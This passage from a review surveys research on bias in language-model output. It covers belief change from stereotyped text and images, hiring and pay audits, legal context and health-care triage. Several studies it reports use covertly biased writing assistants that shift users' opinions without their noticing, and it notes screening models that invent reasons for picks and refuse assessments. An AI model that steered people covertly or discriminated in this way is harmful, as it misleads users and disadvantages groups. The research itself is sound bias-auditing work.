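Next, an auditor needs to measure exposure by finding out which caseworkers read the leaflet, how closely and how often, and what else they read about benefit fraud that year. The chatbot's logs won't show this, because the office handed the text round on paper.

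To measure changes in belief, researchers could ask caseworkers before and after the training what share of fraud cases involve Somali claimants, and compare their answers with those of colleagues whose leaflet used a mix of names. For a Somali claimant who picks up the leaflet in the waiting room, the belief that matters may be about herself, such as whether the office will treat her as a suspect.

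The last step is a change in behavior. The evidence for it is how many Somali files caseworkers pull for extra checks, and whether Somali tenants with good claims stop applying.

Stereotyped text doesn't always change a reader's beliefs or conduct. A caseworker may read the leaflet and not believe it, or believe it and still follow the same checklist for every file. Text can also affect conduct without changing beliefs. A trainer in a hurry may copy the Somali names into her own slides without holding any view about Somalis, so biased conduct doesn't prove a biased belief.

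### Where the harm lies

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) propose defining representational harm as a change in how someone thinks or feels that may injure that person or somebody else. They found that nearly all existing definitions pointed to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or incitement to violence. In one of their examples, an algorithm rates an applicant as a credit risk but still approves the loan. He loses no money, but if the rating wrongly makes him think less of himself, he has suffered a representational harm.

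Psychologists already have questionnaires for many of these changes, including scales for social anxiety, distress and the sense of belonging to a group. Chien and Danks describe a conversation where such questionnaires might help, in which a user asks ChatGPT for famous football players and gets a list of men. The harm to a girl who plays football depends on whether the list makes her think the sport is less open to her. A questionnaire about her confidence, given before and after she reads the list, could detect that change.

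Chien and Danks acknowledge that following the harm itself might take years or decades, by which time nobody could trace it to one conversation. Questionnaires after every chat would irritate users, and those who answered might not be typical. They therefore expect researchers to rely on behaviour much of the time, but only as a clue to an unseen change.

Corvi and colleagues, by contrast, hold that the harm occurs when the system generates the text, and they treat changes in belief and feeling as further effects, which may be immediate or delayed. They regard Chien and Danks's list of psychological effects as a complement to their own work, but the disagreement matters a great deal for measurement. If Corvi and colleagues are right, annotators can find the harm in the outputs, whereas on Chien and Danks's view they can find only a possible cause of it, and researchers must also study the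 readers.

Both views have difficult cases. A draft that someone deletes unread seems not to have entrenched anything. On the other side, a woman who has heard the same insult all her life may show no change on any questionnaire when a chatbot repeats it, although it has plainly demeaned her. One can accept that the insult wrongs her whatever its effects and still treat those effects as an open question. The common claim that biased chatbots make society more prejudiced is about effects, so it needs evidence from studies of people. Corvi and colleagues themselves recommend experiments on human behaviour over time to study one effect, the loss of public participation.

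### Pictures of people at work

The early experiments used image search. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's pictures for 45 occupations with American labour statistics. The pictures slightly exaggerated gender imbalances and slightly underrepresented women overall. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, about 45 per cent of the people pictured would be women.

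According to Labroots' *Google image search results can shift gender bias*, the researchers tested whether such pictures change beliefs by asking people how many men and women worked in a given job. Two weeks later they showed them search results with an altered gender balance and asked again. The first estimates were fairly accurate, and the pictures shifted them by about 7 per cent, which Labroots describes as the pictures' share of the second estimate. On that reading, someone who thought women made up half of a profession and then saw results showing 90 per cent women would raise their estimate to about 53 per cent.

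That is a small change from a single look, but it could still matter across a population. Chien and Danks point out that an effect too slight to concern one job applicant can add up over a whole group's applications.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared how pictures and text affect people's gender associations. They recruited 450 Americans, and 423 finished the task. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations, another searched Google News for written descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male. Associations with either gender were about 0.06 stronger after the picture searches. The text group did not differ from the control group.

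This result may not carry over to chatbots, because the news text had less bias to pass on. In a separate analysis of almost 3,000 social categories, Guilbeault and colleagues found weaker gender associations in news text than in pictures. A sentence can leave out a doctor's gender, as in "The doctor administered the test", but a photograph of a doctor usually shows it. Chatbot stories usually give characters names and pronouns, so in this respect they resemble photographs more than news reports.

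The Independent's *Pictures on the internet show dramatic gender bias, study finds* reports that people in the experiment who had searched for pictures also showed stronger unconscious bias, which seemed to last for days. Evidence of such a delayed effect is rare.

Two other studies come a little closer to measuring conduct. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found that gender bias in a widely used search engine reflects the surrounding society's gender inequality, and that exposure to this bias led people to think and act in ways that reinforce the inequality. In an experiment with 459 people, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* found that searching for pictures of occupations changed hiring preferences as well as beliefs about age and gender. Stated preferences are closer to conduct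 than estimates are, but these did not affect anyone's employment.

### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people pick up a bias from AI and keep using it on new cases. Most of the experiments, which involved 1,401 people in total, had no social content. In one, participants looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group was more happy or more sad. They then saw the answer of an AI that leaned towards "sad". The share of groups they called sad rose from about 51 per cent at first to 61 per cent by the last round, although only half of the groups were more sad than happy.

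Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. People who saw other people's answers did not drift in this way. The difference arose partly because the AI's answers were more biased than the human ones, but also because of the label, since participants reached only 55 per cent when the researchers presented the AI as a human.

A further experiment, with 100 people, used pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. Participants chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. The share of choices that went to the White man rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent after participants saw the generated pictures. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent.

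The researchers had just told the first group that the pictures showed financial managers, so some participants may have taken the pictures as a hint about the expected answer. Glickman and Sharot also do not establish how long the change lasts. Neither experiment tested written stereotypes, but the one with financial managers shows that generated pictures can shift a social judgement for a short time, and the one with faces suggests that repetition strengthens a bias.

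### Generated descriptions and essays

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) used written stereotypes in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked words that fitted each stranger's character. Without advice, they gave men and women somewhat stereotyped traits. They then did the task again with advice that they believed came from an AI analysing the faces. In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the advice, a description of about 30 words, after the researchers prompted it with stereotyped, neutral or counter-stereotyped traits.

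Stereotyped descriptions increased the participants' bias, and counter-stereotyped ones reversed it. In the third experiment, the gap between the traits people chose for men and for women was about half the gap in the AI's descriptions. Neutral descriptions removed the original bias in that experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5's wording was less constrained.

These effects are large, but the description stayed on the screen while people chose. They may have believed the AI's description of a stranger without changing their views of men and women in general. To tell the difference, the researchers would have had to remove the AI and show people more faces.

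Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, studied writers rather than readers. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for the person in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some had a neutral assistant, and some had one that the researchers had secretly told to suggest traditionally male jobs for men and female jobs for women. The researchers counted a job as stereotyped if more than 60 per cent of American workers in it shared the person's gender. They also used a classifier to find "agentic" sentences, which describe someone as independent or driven to achieve.

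| Help with writing | Stereotyped job | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 75% | 63% |
| Neutral assistant | 39% | 68% | 64% |
| Biased assistant | 71% | 72% | 48% |

The biased assistant changed how students wrote about women but had little effect on how they wrote about men. None of the students who used it reported anything unusual about its suggestions. The experiment measured the students' essays but not their beliefs afterwards, so it doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes". When the biased assistant wrote essays by itself, it chose a stereotyped job 74 per cent of the time, so many students may just have accepted its suggestion to finish their coursework. The assistant was also far more biased than a normal one, as a comparison with the neutral version shows.

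The essays still matter because other people read them. A student whose beliefs about women haven't changed can still pass on a stereotyped career plan, just as the trainer passes on her slides. Suggesting text that goes against stereotypes may not prevent this. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Hossain and colleagues, 2024) found that people kept writing stereotyped stories even when a predictive-text tool suggested words that went against the stereotype. Single words probably have less influence than the full descriptions that reversed people's bias in Allan and colleagues' experiments.

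Telling readers that a machine wrote some of what they are reading doesn't seem to make them more wary. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked Spanish speakers to judge biased statements derived from Google's autocomplete, mixed with unbiased facts written by people. Participants who were told that part of the material was AI-generated agreed with the statements as much as the others did and answered no more slowly. The study tested the effect of this disclosure, not of the text itself, so it can't show whether the statements changed anyone's views.

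### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The best evidence that generated text changes attitudes comes from experiments on writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that suggested text for one side. These people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with that side, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. Their opinions had also moved towards that side in a survey afterwards. Hossain and colleagues' experiment lacks this kind of evidence.

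Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) also found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes, in two experiments with 2,582 people (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Most participants did not notice the bias. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

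Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not stop the suggestions from shifting their attitudes, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. One explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing an opinion down. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe how people writing with an assistant begin by judging its suggestion instead of working out what they think. They still feel in full control because they can always edit the text.

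These experiments used generated text, unlike the image studies, and asked for people's views after they had finished writing, unlike the essay and first-impression studies. But the suggestions argued for positions on public questions and did not portray social groups. An opinion about standardised tests may be easier to change than one about Somalis, and people are more likely to hide a prejudice from a survey. Because suggestions changed views more than ready-made arguments did, a caseworker who drafts the housing office's leaflet with the chatbot may change her mind more than the colleagues who read it.

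### What a long-term study would need

Together these experiments make it plausible that biased output changes people, but nearly all cover a single session. A better study would start by assigning exposure at random. People who choose to use a chatbot heavily may differ from others in age, work and politics, so researchers who simply surveyed heavy and light users could mistake the effects of those differences for the chatbot's influence. Because it would be unethical to give an office a chatbot made more prejudiced, researchers could give half of a large group of offices the ordinary chatbot and the other half a version instructed to avoid stereotypes.

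Generated text now appears in so much of what people read that few could serve as an unexposed control group. The study would therefore have to compare people who read more biased text with people who read less biased text, and the difference between the two groups would probably be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, it would need about 1,600 people in each group, and more if it assigned whole offices rather than individuals to each group.

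Caseworkers should use the chatbot for their ordinary work while researchers, with the caseworkers' consent, record what it shows them. The researchers should ask about beliefs before the study starts and again weeks and months later, when nobody has the text in view. They should also disguise these questions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with 616 people on spoken conversations about feminism, put its main question among others on social media and climate change. Its control group recorded their views aloud without talking to an AI, which separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of thinking about the subject. A study of caseworkers could use both methods.

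The study would also need to compare the chatbot with other media. Kay and colleagues draw on cultivation theory, the idea that television's portrayal of the world gradually shapes viewers' beliefs about it. If a year of the evening news changes caseworkers' beliefs about Somalis ten times as much as a year with the chatbot, the chatbot's contribution is real but minor. To test whether it matters that a machine wrote the text, some offices could receive training material by human writers with the same mix of names.

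Simulated readers are a poor substitute for real ones, though they would be much cheaper. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models' predictions with how 391 people updated their beliefs after reading forum messages on three topics, and the models predicted these changes poorly. Simulations also can't supply the evidence about conduct, which would have to come from the offices' records of which files caseworkers chose to check and which tenants stopped applying.

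## Unequal treatment in hiring and pay

Allocational harm in hiring is easier to document than a change in beliefs because employers keep records of who applied, whom they interviewed and what they paid the people they hired. But employers rarely share these records with outsiders, so researchers mostly test the software that sorts applications.

### From application to shortlist

Suppose 400 people apply for the job at the housing office. Recruitment software stores each application, extracts the text of the résumé, and combines it in a prompt with the job description and the office's instructions. A language model then produces a judgement. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six forms this judgement can take: a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. A recruiter looks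 at the results, opens some of the applications, probably starting with the best-rated, and decides whom to interview.

Some screeners rank résumés with an embedding model instead of generating text. The model turns the job description and each résumé into a long list of numbers, and the résumés whose numbers most closely match the job description's rank highest.

Several parts of a job application can reveal an applicant's demographic group. The name is usually at the top of the résumé, and a women's football club, a prize from a Somali community group or a graduation date can reveal as much further down. The dialect of a cover letter can also be a cue. Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect alone changed which jobs models suggested for a writer. The recruiter sees these cues too, so a name that didn't change the model's score can still affect who gets an interview.

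### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Researchers isolate the effect of a name with a paired audit, in which they give a system two inputs that differ only in the demographic cue and compare the outputs. Economists had already used this method on human employers by sending them invented applications. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants with typically White names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

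In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models in the role of employer. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview. The study measured the selection gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of candidates who receive a resource, in this case an interview.

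Most pairs reveal nothing about bias, because both candidates get the same answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, the answers differed in 1,396 pairs. Only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 of these, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. All the other pairs add equally to both groups' totals, so the selection gap is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of pairs:

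(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could have produced such a lopsided split. If neither race had an advantage, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 698 would go each way. The test takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts 1 as a small correction, squares the result and divides it by the sum of the counts:

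(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so it is very unlikely to explain a value of 185.6. Because pairs that share an advertisement are not fully independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a plausible range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later clearly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps are weak evidence because they would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

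The researchers ran a similar test for gender on 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs each. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was again the exception, favouring men by 1.92 points. The table gives results for nine of the models, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero, and the callback rates come from the race test.

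| Model | Released | Called back | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
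| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

### How to read these gaps

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points that a recent field experiment found at large American companies. That comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because it called back 91 per cent of candidates. At that rate, a gap of 2.12 points means that White-named candidates got about 2 per cent more callbacks than Black-named ones, compared with 50 per cent more in the 2004 experiment. The gap looks more serious when measured by rejections, since the model rejected about 10 per cent of Black-named candidates and 8 per cent of White-named ones. The largest effect in the table, in both percentage points and relative callbacks, is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women. It called back only a quarter of candidates, and women got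 roughly a quarter more callbacks than men.

A model can respond to names even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7 per cent, with the White-named candidate winning 871 and the Black-named candidate 904. A person can therefore still lose an interview because of her name, even if the averages are fair. Some of these differences may be random, because hosted models can vary their answers to an identical prompt even on settings meant to prevent it. Roy and colleagues asked every question 20 times for that reason, whereas Gao and colleagues relied on a single answer.

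The experiment is well controlled but narrow. The models had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning of the GPT-5 models, which an employer might leave on. The prompt gave the company, job title, place and date of the advertisement but no description of the work, so the models had little to compare a candidate with. Many of the models are smaller and cheaper than their developers' best, although an employer with thousands of applications might well choose one of these.

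GPT-oss-120b called back 13 per cent of candidates in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, although both tests used the same instructions and the same set of advertisements. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. If a model's callback rate can shift that much between two runs, a gap of half a point deserves little weight.

The claim that bias reversed between generations also rests on one model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the training text and later became more precise. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, 2025) also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suspect post-training is the cause. That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after post-training, as Eloundou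 and colleagues did for name bias in chats.

### Why other audits disagree

An audit from two years earlier had very different results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put 120 names on more than 500 real résumés and matched them to job descriptions in nine occupations. White names had the advantage in 85.1 per cent of tests, Black names in 8.6 per cent and neither in 6.3 per cent, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. These figures show how often White or Black names did better, but not by how much.

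Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, not chatbots. Developers tune embedding models mainly to match texts with each other, so these models may have missed whatever reversed the bias in chatbots. White names appear more often in American text than Black names, and Wilson and Caliskan found that the choice between keeping this difference and using equally common names could determine whether most tests favoured White or Black names. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2 per cent.

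The type of software can't explain every disagreement, because audits of the same model have also had conflicting results. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to give about 361,000 invented résumés a score out of 100, and it favoured women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two further audits of a single version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but found discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

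#### Combining race and gender

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers group the candidates. In An and colleagues' study, Black women scored 0.379 points higher than White men, White women scored 0.223 points higher, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower. If the groups are equal in size, Black candidates average (0.379 − 0.303) / 2, or about 0.04 points above White men, and White candidates average 0.223 / 2, or about 0.11 points above White men. A comparison by race alone therefore shows a gap of only 0.07 points, although Black men scored lowest of the four groups.

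Gao and colleagues report a single race gap for each model, combining men and women, which could conceal a penalty for Black men. A model can favor Black names on average and still penalize Black men if it scores Black women high enough. There is some reason to suspect such a penalty. An and colleagues later extended their experiment to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. All five scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

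GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points out of 100 could mean that it marked about one Black man in 16 down by five points and treated the rest normally. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, those five points could decide whether a candidate got an interview. About 35 per cent of all candidates would pass that cut-off. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than White men's, while White women's would be 1.4 percentage points higher and Black women's 1.7 percentage points higher. No employer made these decisions, and a different cut-off would give different gaps.

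#### The form of the question

An audit's findings can also depend on whether it asks models for scores or yes-or-no answers. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs and checked whether four recent models rated the candidates lower. Nemotron-3-Ultra's average score fell for all 14 jobs, but its yes-or-no answers became less favourable for only two. For a software engineer's job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. If yes-or-no answers barely change when qualifications are missing, they may also fail to show a moderate effect of a candidate's name, and Gao and colleagues used only yes-or-no answers.

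In side-by-side comparisons of two candidates, all four models in Roy and colleagues' study picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. An auditor who always put the candidate with the White-sounding name first would mistake this order effect for racial bias.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested how models compare two résumés when they may decline to choose. In some pairs one candidate was clearly better qualified. In others the two were equal, so the right answer was to decline. Several models picked someone from the equal pairs anyway, and some justified the choice with invented reasons such as better formatting. When forced to choose, the models picked White men least often, although GPT-5's choices were almost even.

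When one candidate was better, the models made mistakes in favour of each group at similar rates. This suggests that the bias acts mostly as a tie-breaker. It would still affect many decisions in a competitive job market, because many applicants have similar qualifications.

The results also depended on the demographic cue and the job. Models were generally more likely to choose between equally qualified candidates when a résumé mentioned an award from a group such as an association of Black professionals than when only the name suggested race. For a sales job that required German, the preference for Black and female candidates shrank or reversed. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also found that penalties and rewards varied with the model, the type of résumé and the group.

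That audit also shows why some published effects look enormous. Researchers often report Cohen's d, which divides the average difference between two groups by the spread of scores within them, and they usually call 0.8 large. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports values above 2. But d can be large even when the difference is small, if a model gives nearly every candidate in a group the same score. If the spread is half a point, a one-point difference produces a d of 2, though one point out of 100 may not change anyone's prospects.

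### Names in India and Japan

Most audits use American names and American ideas of race. Roy and colleagues used job descriptions from India and compared applicants whose surnames are associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with applicants who had other surnames. On average, surnames had no significant effect on the models' scores or shortlisting. But when they asked the same models to invent names for workers, only 8 to 11 per cent were from the protected groups, which make up about 29 per cent of the population.

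Individual scores could still differ a lot. For one software job, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is on the protected list, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some favored the protected surname, so they show that the scores are erratic rather than that the models are biased against a caste.

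Roy and colleagues also tested 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States. Three of the models showed no significant differences between groups. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29. For the same surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction describes "little or no bias" in any of the models, which is hard to reconcile with Nemotron-3-Ultra's results.

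In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models in Japanese. They converted 60 real résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. Four of the five models showed a clear preference for women, while Llama 3.3 70B's was too small to distinguish from zero. Women hold about 11 per cent of management posts in Japan, so the models evidently weren't copying Japanese employers' habits, which fits the idea that the preference comes from post-training.

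Hoffstedde and colleagues tried two remedies that an employer could apply without access to the model's inner workings. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference. Deleting the name removed almost all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused to assess 42 per cent of the candidates. The study's résumés contained few other signs of gender, so deleting the name would do less for a real applicant whose résumé mentions a women's college or a career break to have children.

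### What the recruiter does with the advice

Employers often answer concerns about biased screening tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. In a 2024 survey, only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Review helps only if reviewers notice a biased recommendation and overrule it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interview. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations they believed came from an AI, though the researchers had set them in advance.

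Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates about equally. In the severe condition, the "AI" recommended both men of one race and neither of the other. For high-status jobs, participants then favoured the recommended race about 90 per cent of the time, whichever race it was, and for low-status jobs they did so about 85 per cent of the time. With milder bias, modelled on the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested, participants' choices closely matched the recommendations. For high-status jobs, the recommendations favoured White men about 74 per cent of the time, and participants favoured them in 75 per cent of rounds.

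"Favoured" here means only that a participant chose two men of one race and one of the other. Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to split their choices this way. For example, a person who followed the severe recommendations interviewed both White men and one of the two Black men, which is a large selection gap but doesn't exclude a whole group.

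Participants in the experiment also had little to lose by following the advice. When four candidates are equally good and time is short, accepting a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie, and participants had no particular reason to distrust it. They might have resisted advice to reject someone who was clearly better. Still, Castleman and colleagues' results suggest that models are most biased when candidates are closely matched, which is also when a reviewer is least likely to correct them.

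Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions, and previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. A recruiter who has to defend a shortlist to a manager might take more care, or might blame the software.

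### Age and experience in generated résumés

Language models also help people write applications, so bias can enter before any screener sees them. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* found that online media represent women as younger than men across occupations, although American census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. ChatGPT reproduced the pattern when it wrote nearly 40,000 résumés. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and gave them less work experience, according to Walsh, who reported on the study for the University of California. It also rated older male applicants as better qualified.

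These résumés were for imaginary people. A woman who gives the chatbot her real work history leaves it little room to invent her age or years of experience. The risk is greater when she asks for a first draft from a job title alone, or when an employer uses generated résumés as examples of good applicants. Bias in writing and bias in rating can also reinforce each other. If a model gives women shorter careers and then rates longer careers more highly, it puts women at a disadvantage in both steps, even if neither mentions gender.

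### Pay

A model may choose to hire women more often than men and still offer them lower salaries. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 résumés and asked separately whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and what salary to offer. The models were 14.46 per cent more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, and generally rated women as better qualified. But five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less than men on average.

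Across all industries, the gap between the pay offered to women and men with identical résumés was less than 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap was 11 cents, when the model Mistral made offers in consulting. The American pay gap in 2024 was 16 cents, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it includes women and men who often do different jobs. On a $60,000 salary, a 3-cent gap would cost a woman $1,800 a year, and later raises would build on the lower salary.

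The work began as a 2024 thesis and the models are old, but it remains useful because it shows that an audit of callbacks alone can miss a bias in the next decision, or even get its direction wrong. Asking the models to explain their answers, or to respect diversity and fairness, did not reliably reduce the bias. Asking for explanations also had a side effect: the models hired fewer people overall, by as much as 40 per cent in one comparison.

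Applicants also ask chatbots what salary to request. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* tested several versions of ChatGPT, changing the employee's gender, university and degree subject. Gender affected the suggested salary in every version, but less than university or degree subject did. The suggestion also depended heavily on the version and on whether the employee or the employer was asking. This inconsistency is a problem for every user and makes a small gender difference hard for any one of them to notice.

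Bad advice to an applicant can cause allocational harm even when the employer makes no biased decision. If a chatbot advises a woman to ask for $58,000 and a man with the same background to ask for $60,000, an employer who agrees to both requests will pay them unequally. An audit of the employer's screening software would not detect this. The gap would show up only in a comparison of what similar employees earn, which would not reveal that it began in a private chat.

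### The law

American law forbids employers to base hiring decisions on race, sex, disability, an age of 40 or over, and several other characteristics, so a screener can break the law by favouring Black or female applicants as well as by favouring White men. The leading case on screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, after many employers that used its system had turned him down. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated against anyone, and it is not about language models. Mobley sued less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so the rejections he first complained about almost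 certainly involved older kinds of software. None of the audits described here tested Workday's product.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as "high risk", whether or not they use a language model. Providers must show that their systems meet the Act's requirements and monitor them in use. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Auditors must compare selection rates by race and sex, both separately and in combination, which could reveal a penalty that falls only on Black men.

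## Unequal treatment in health care and education

Every job applicant wants an interview, so an audit of hiring can compare how many people in each group get one. Health care is harder to audit because more care is not always better. A triage tool that underrates a woman's chest pain may make her wait too long for a doctor, but it can also put a man at risk by sending him for a needless biopsy. Teaching is also hard to audit because an easy explanation can help one pupil and hold back another.

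Language systems can disadvantage a group in health care or education by making unequal recommendations or by misinterpreting what its members write. A clinic's chatbot may interpret two patients' messages equally well but recommend less care for one because she is poor. Or it may apply the same rules to both but misinterpret one patient's messages because its training data included little text written the way she writes. A paired audit, which compares responses to two versions of a case that differ only in the person's group, can detect unequal recommendations. It tends to miss misinterpretation because both versions use the same wording, often a doctor's.

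### Emergency cases with the identity changed

Mahmud Omar and other researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgent each case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

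UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that AI models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. By contrast, the models more often advised poor patients to have no further tests, and more often suggested CT or MRI scans for rich patients.

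The importance of a ratio of six or seven depends on how often the models recommended an assessment for everyone else. If they did so for one in 100 other patients, they would have done so for six or seven in 100 LGBTQIA+ patients. Mount Sinai itself reported that the models "occasionally" changed their decisions.

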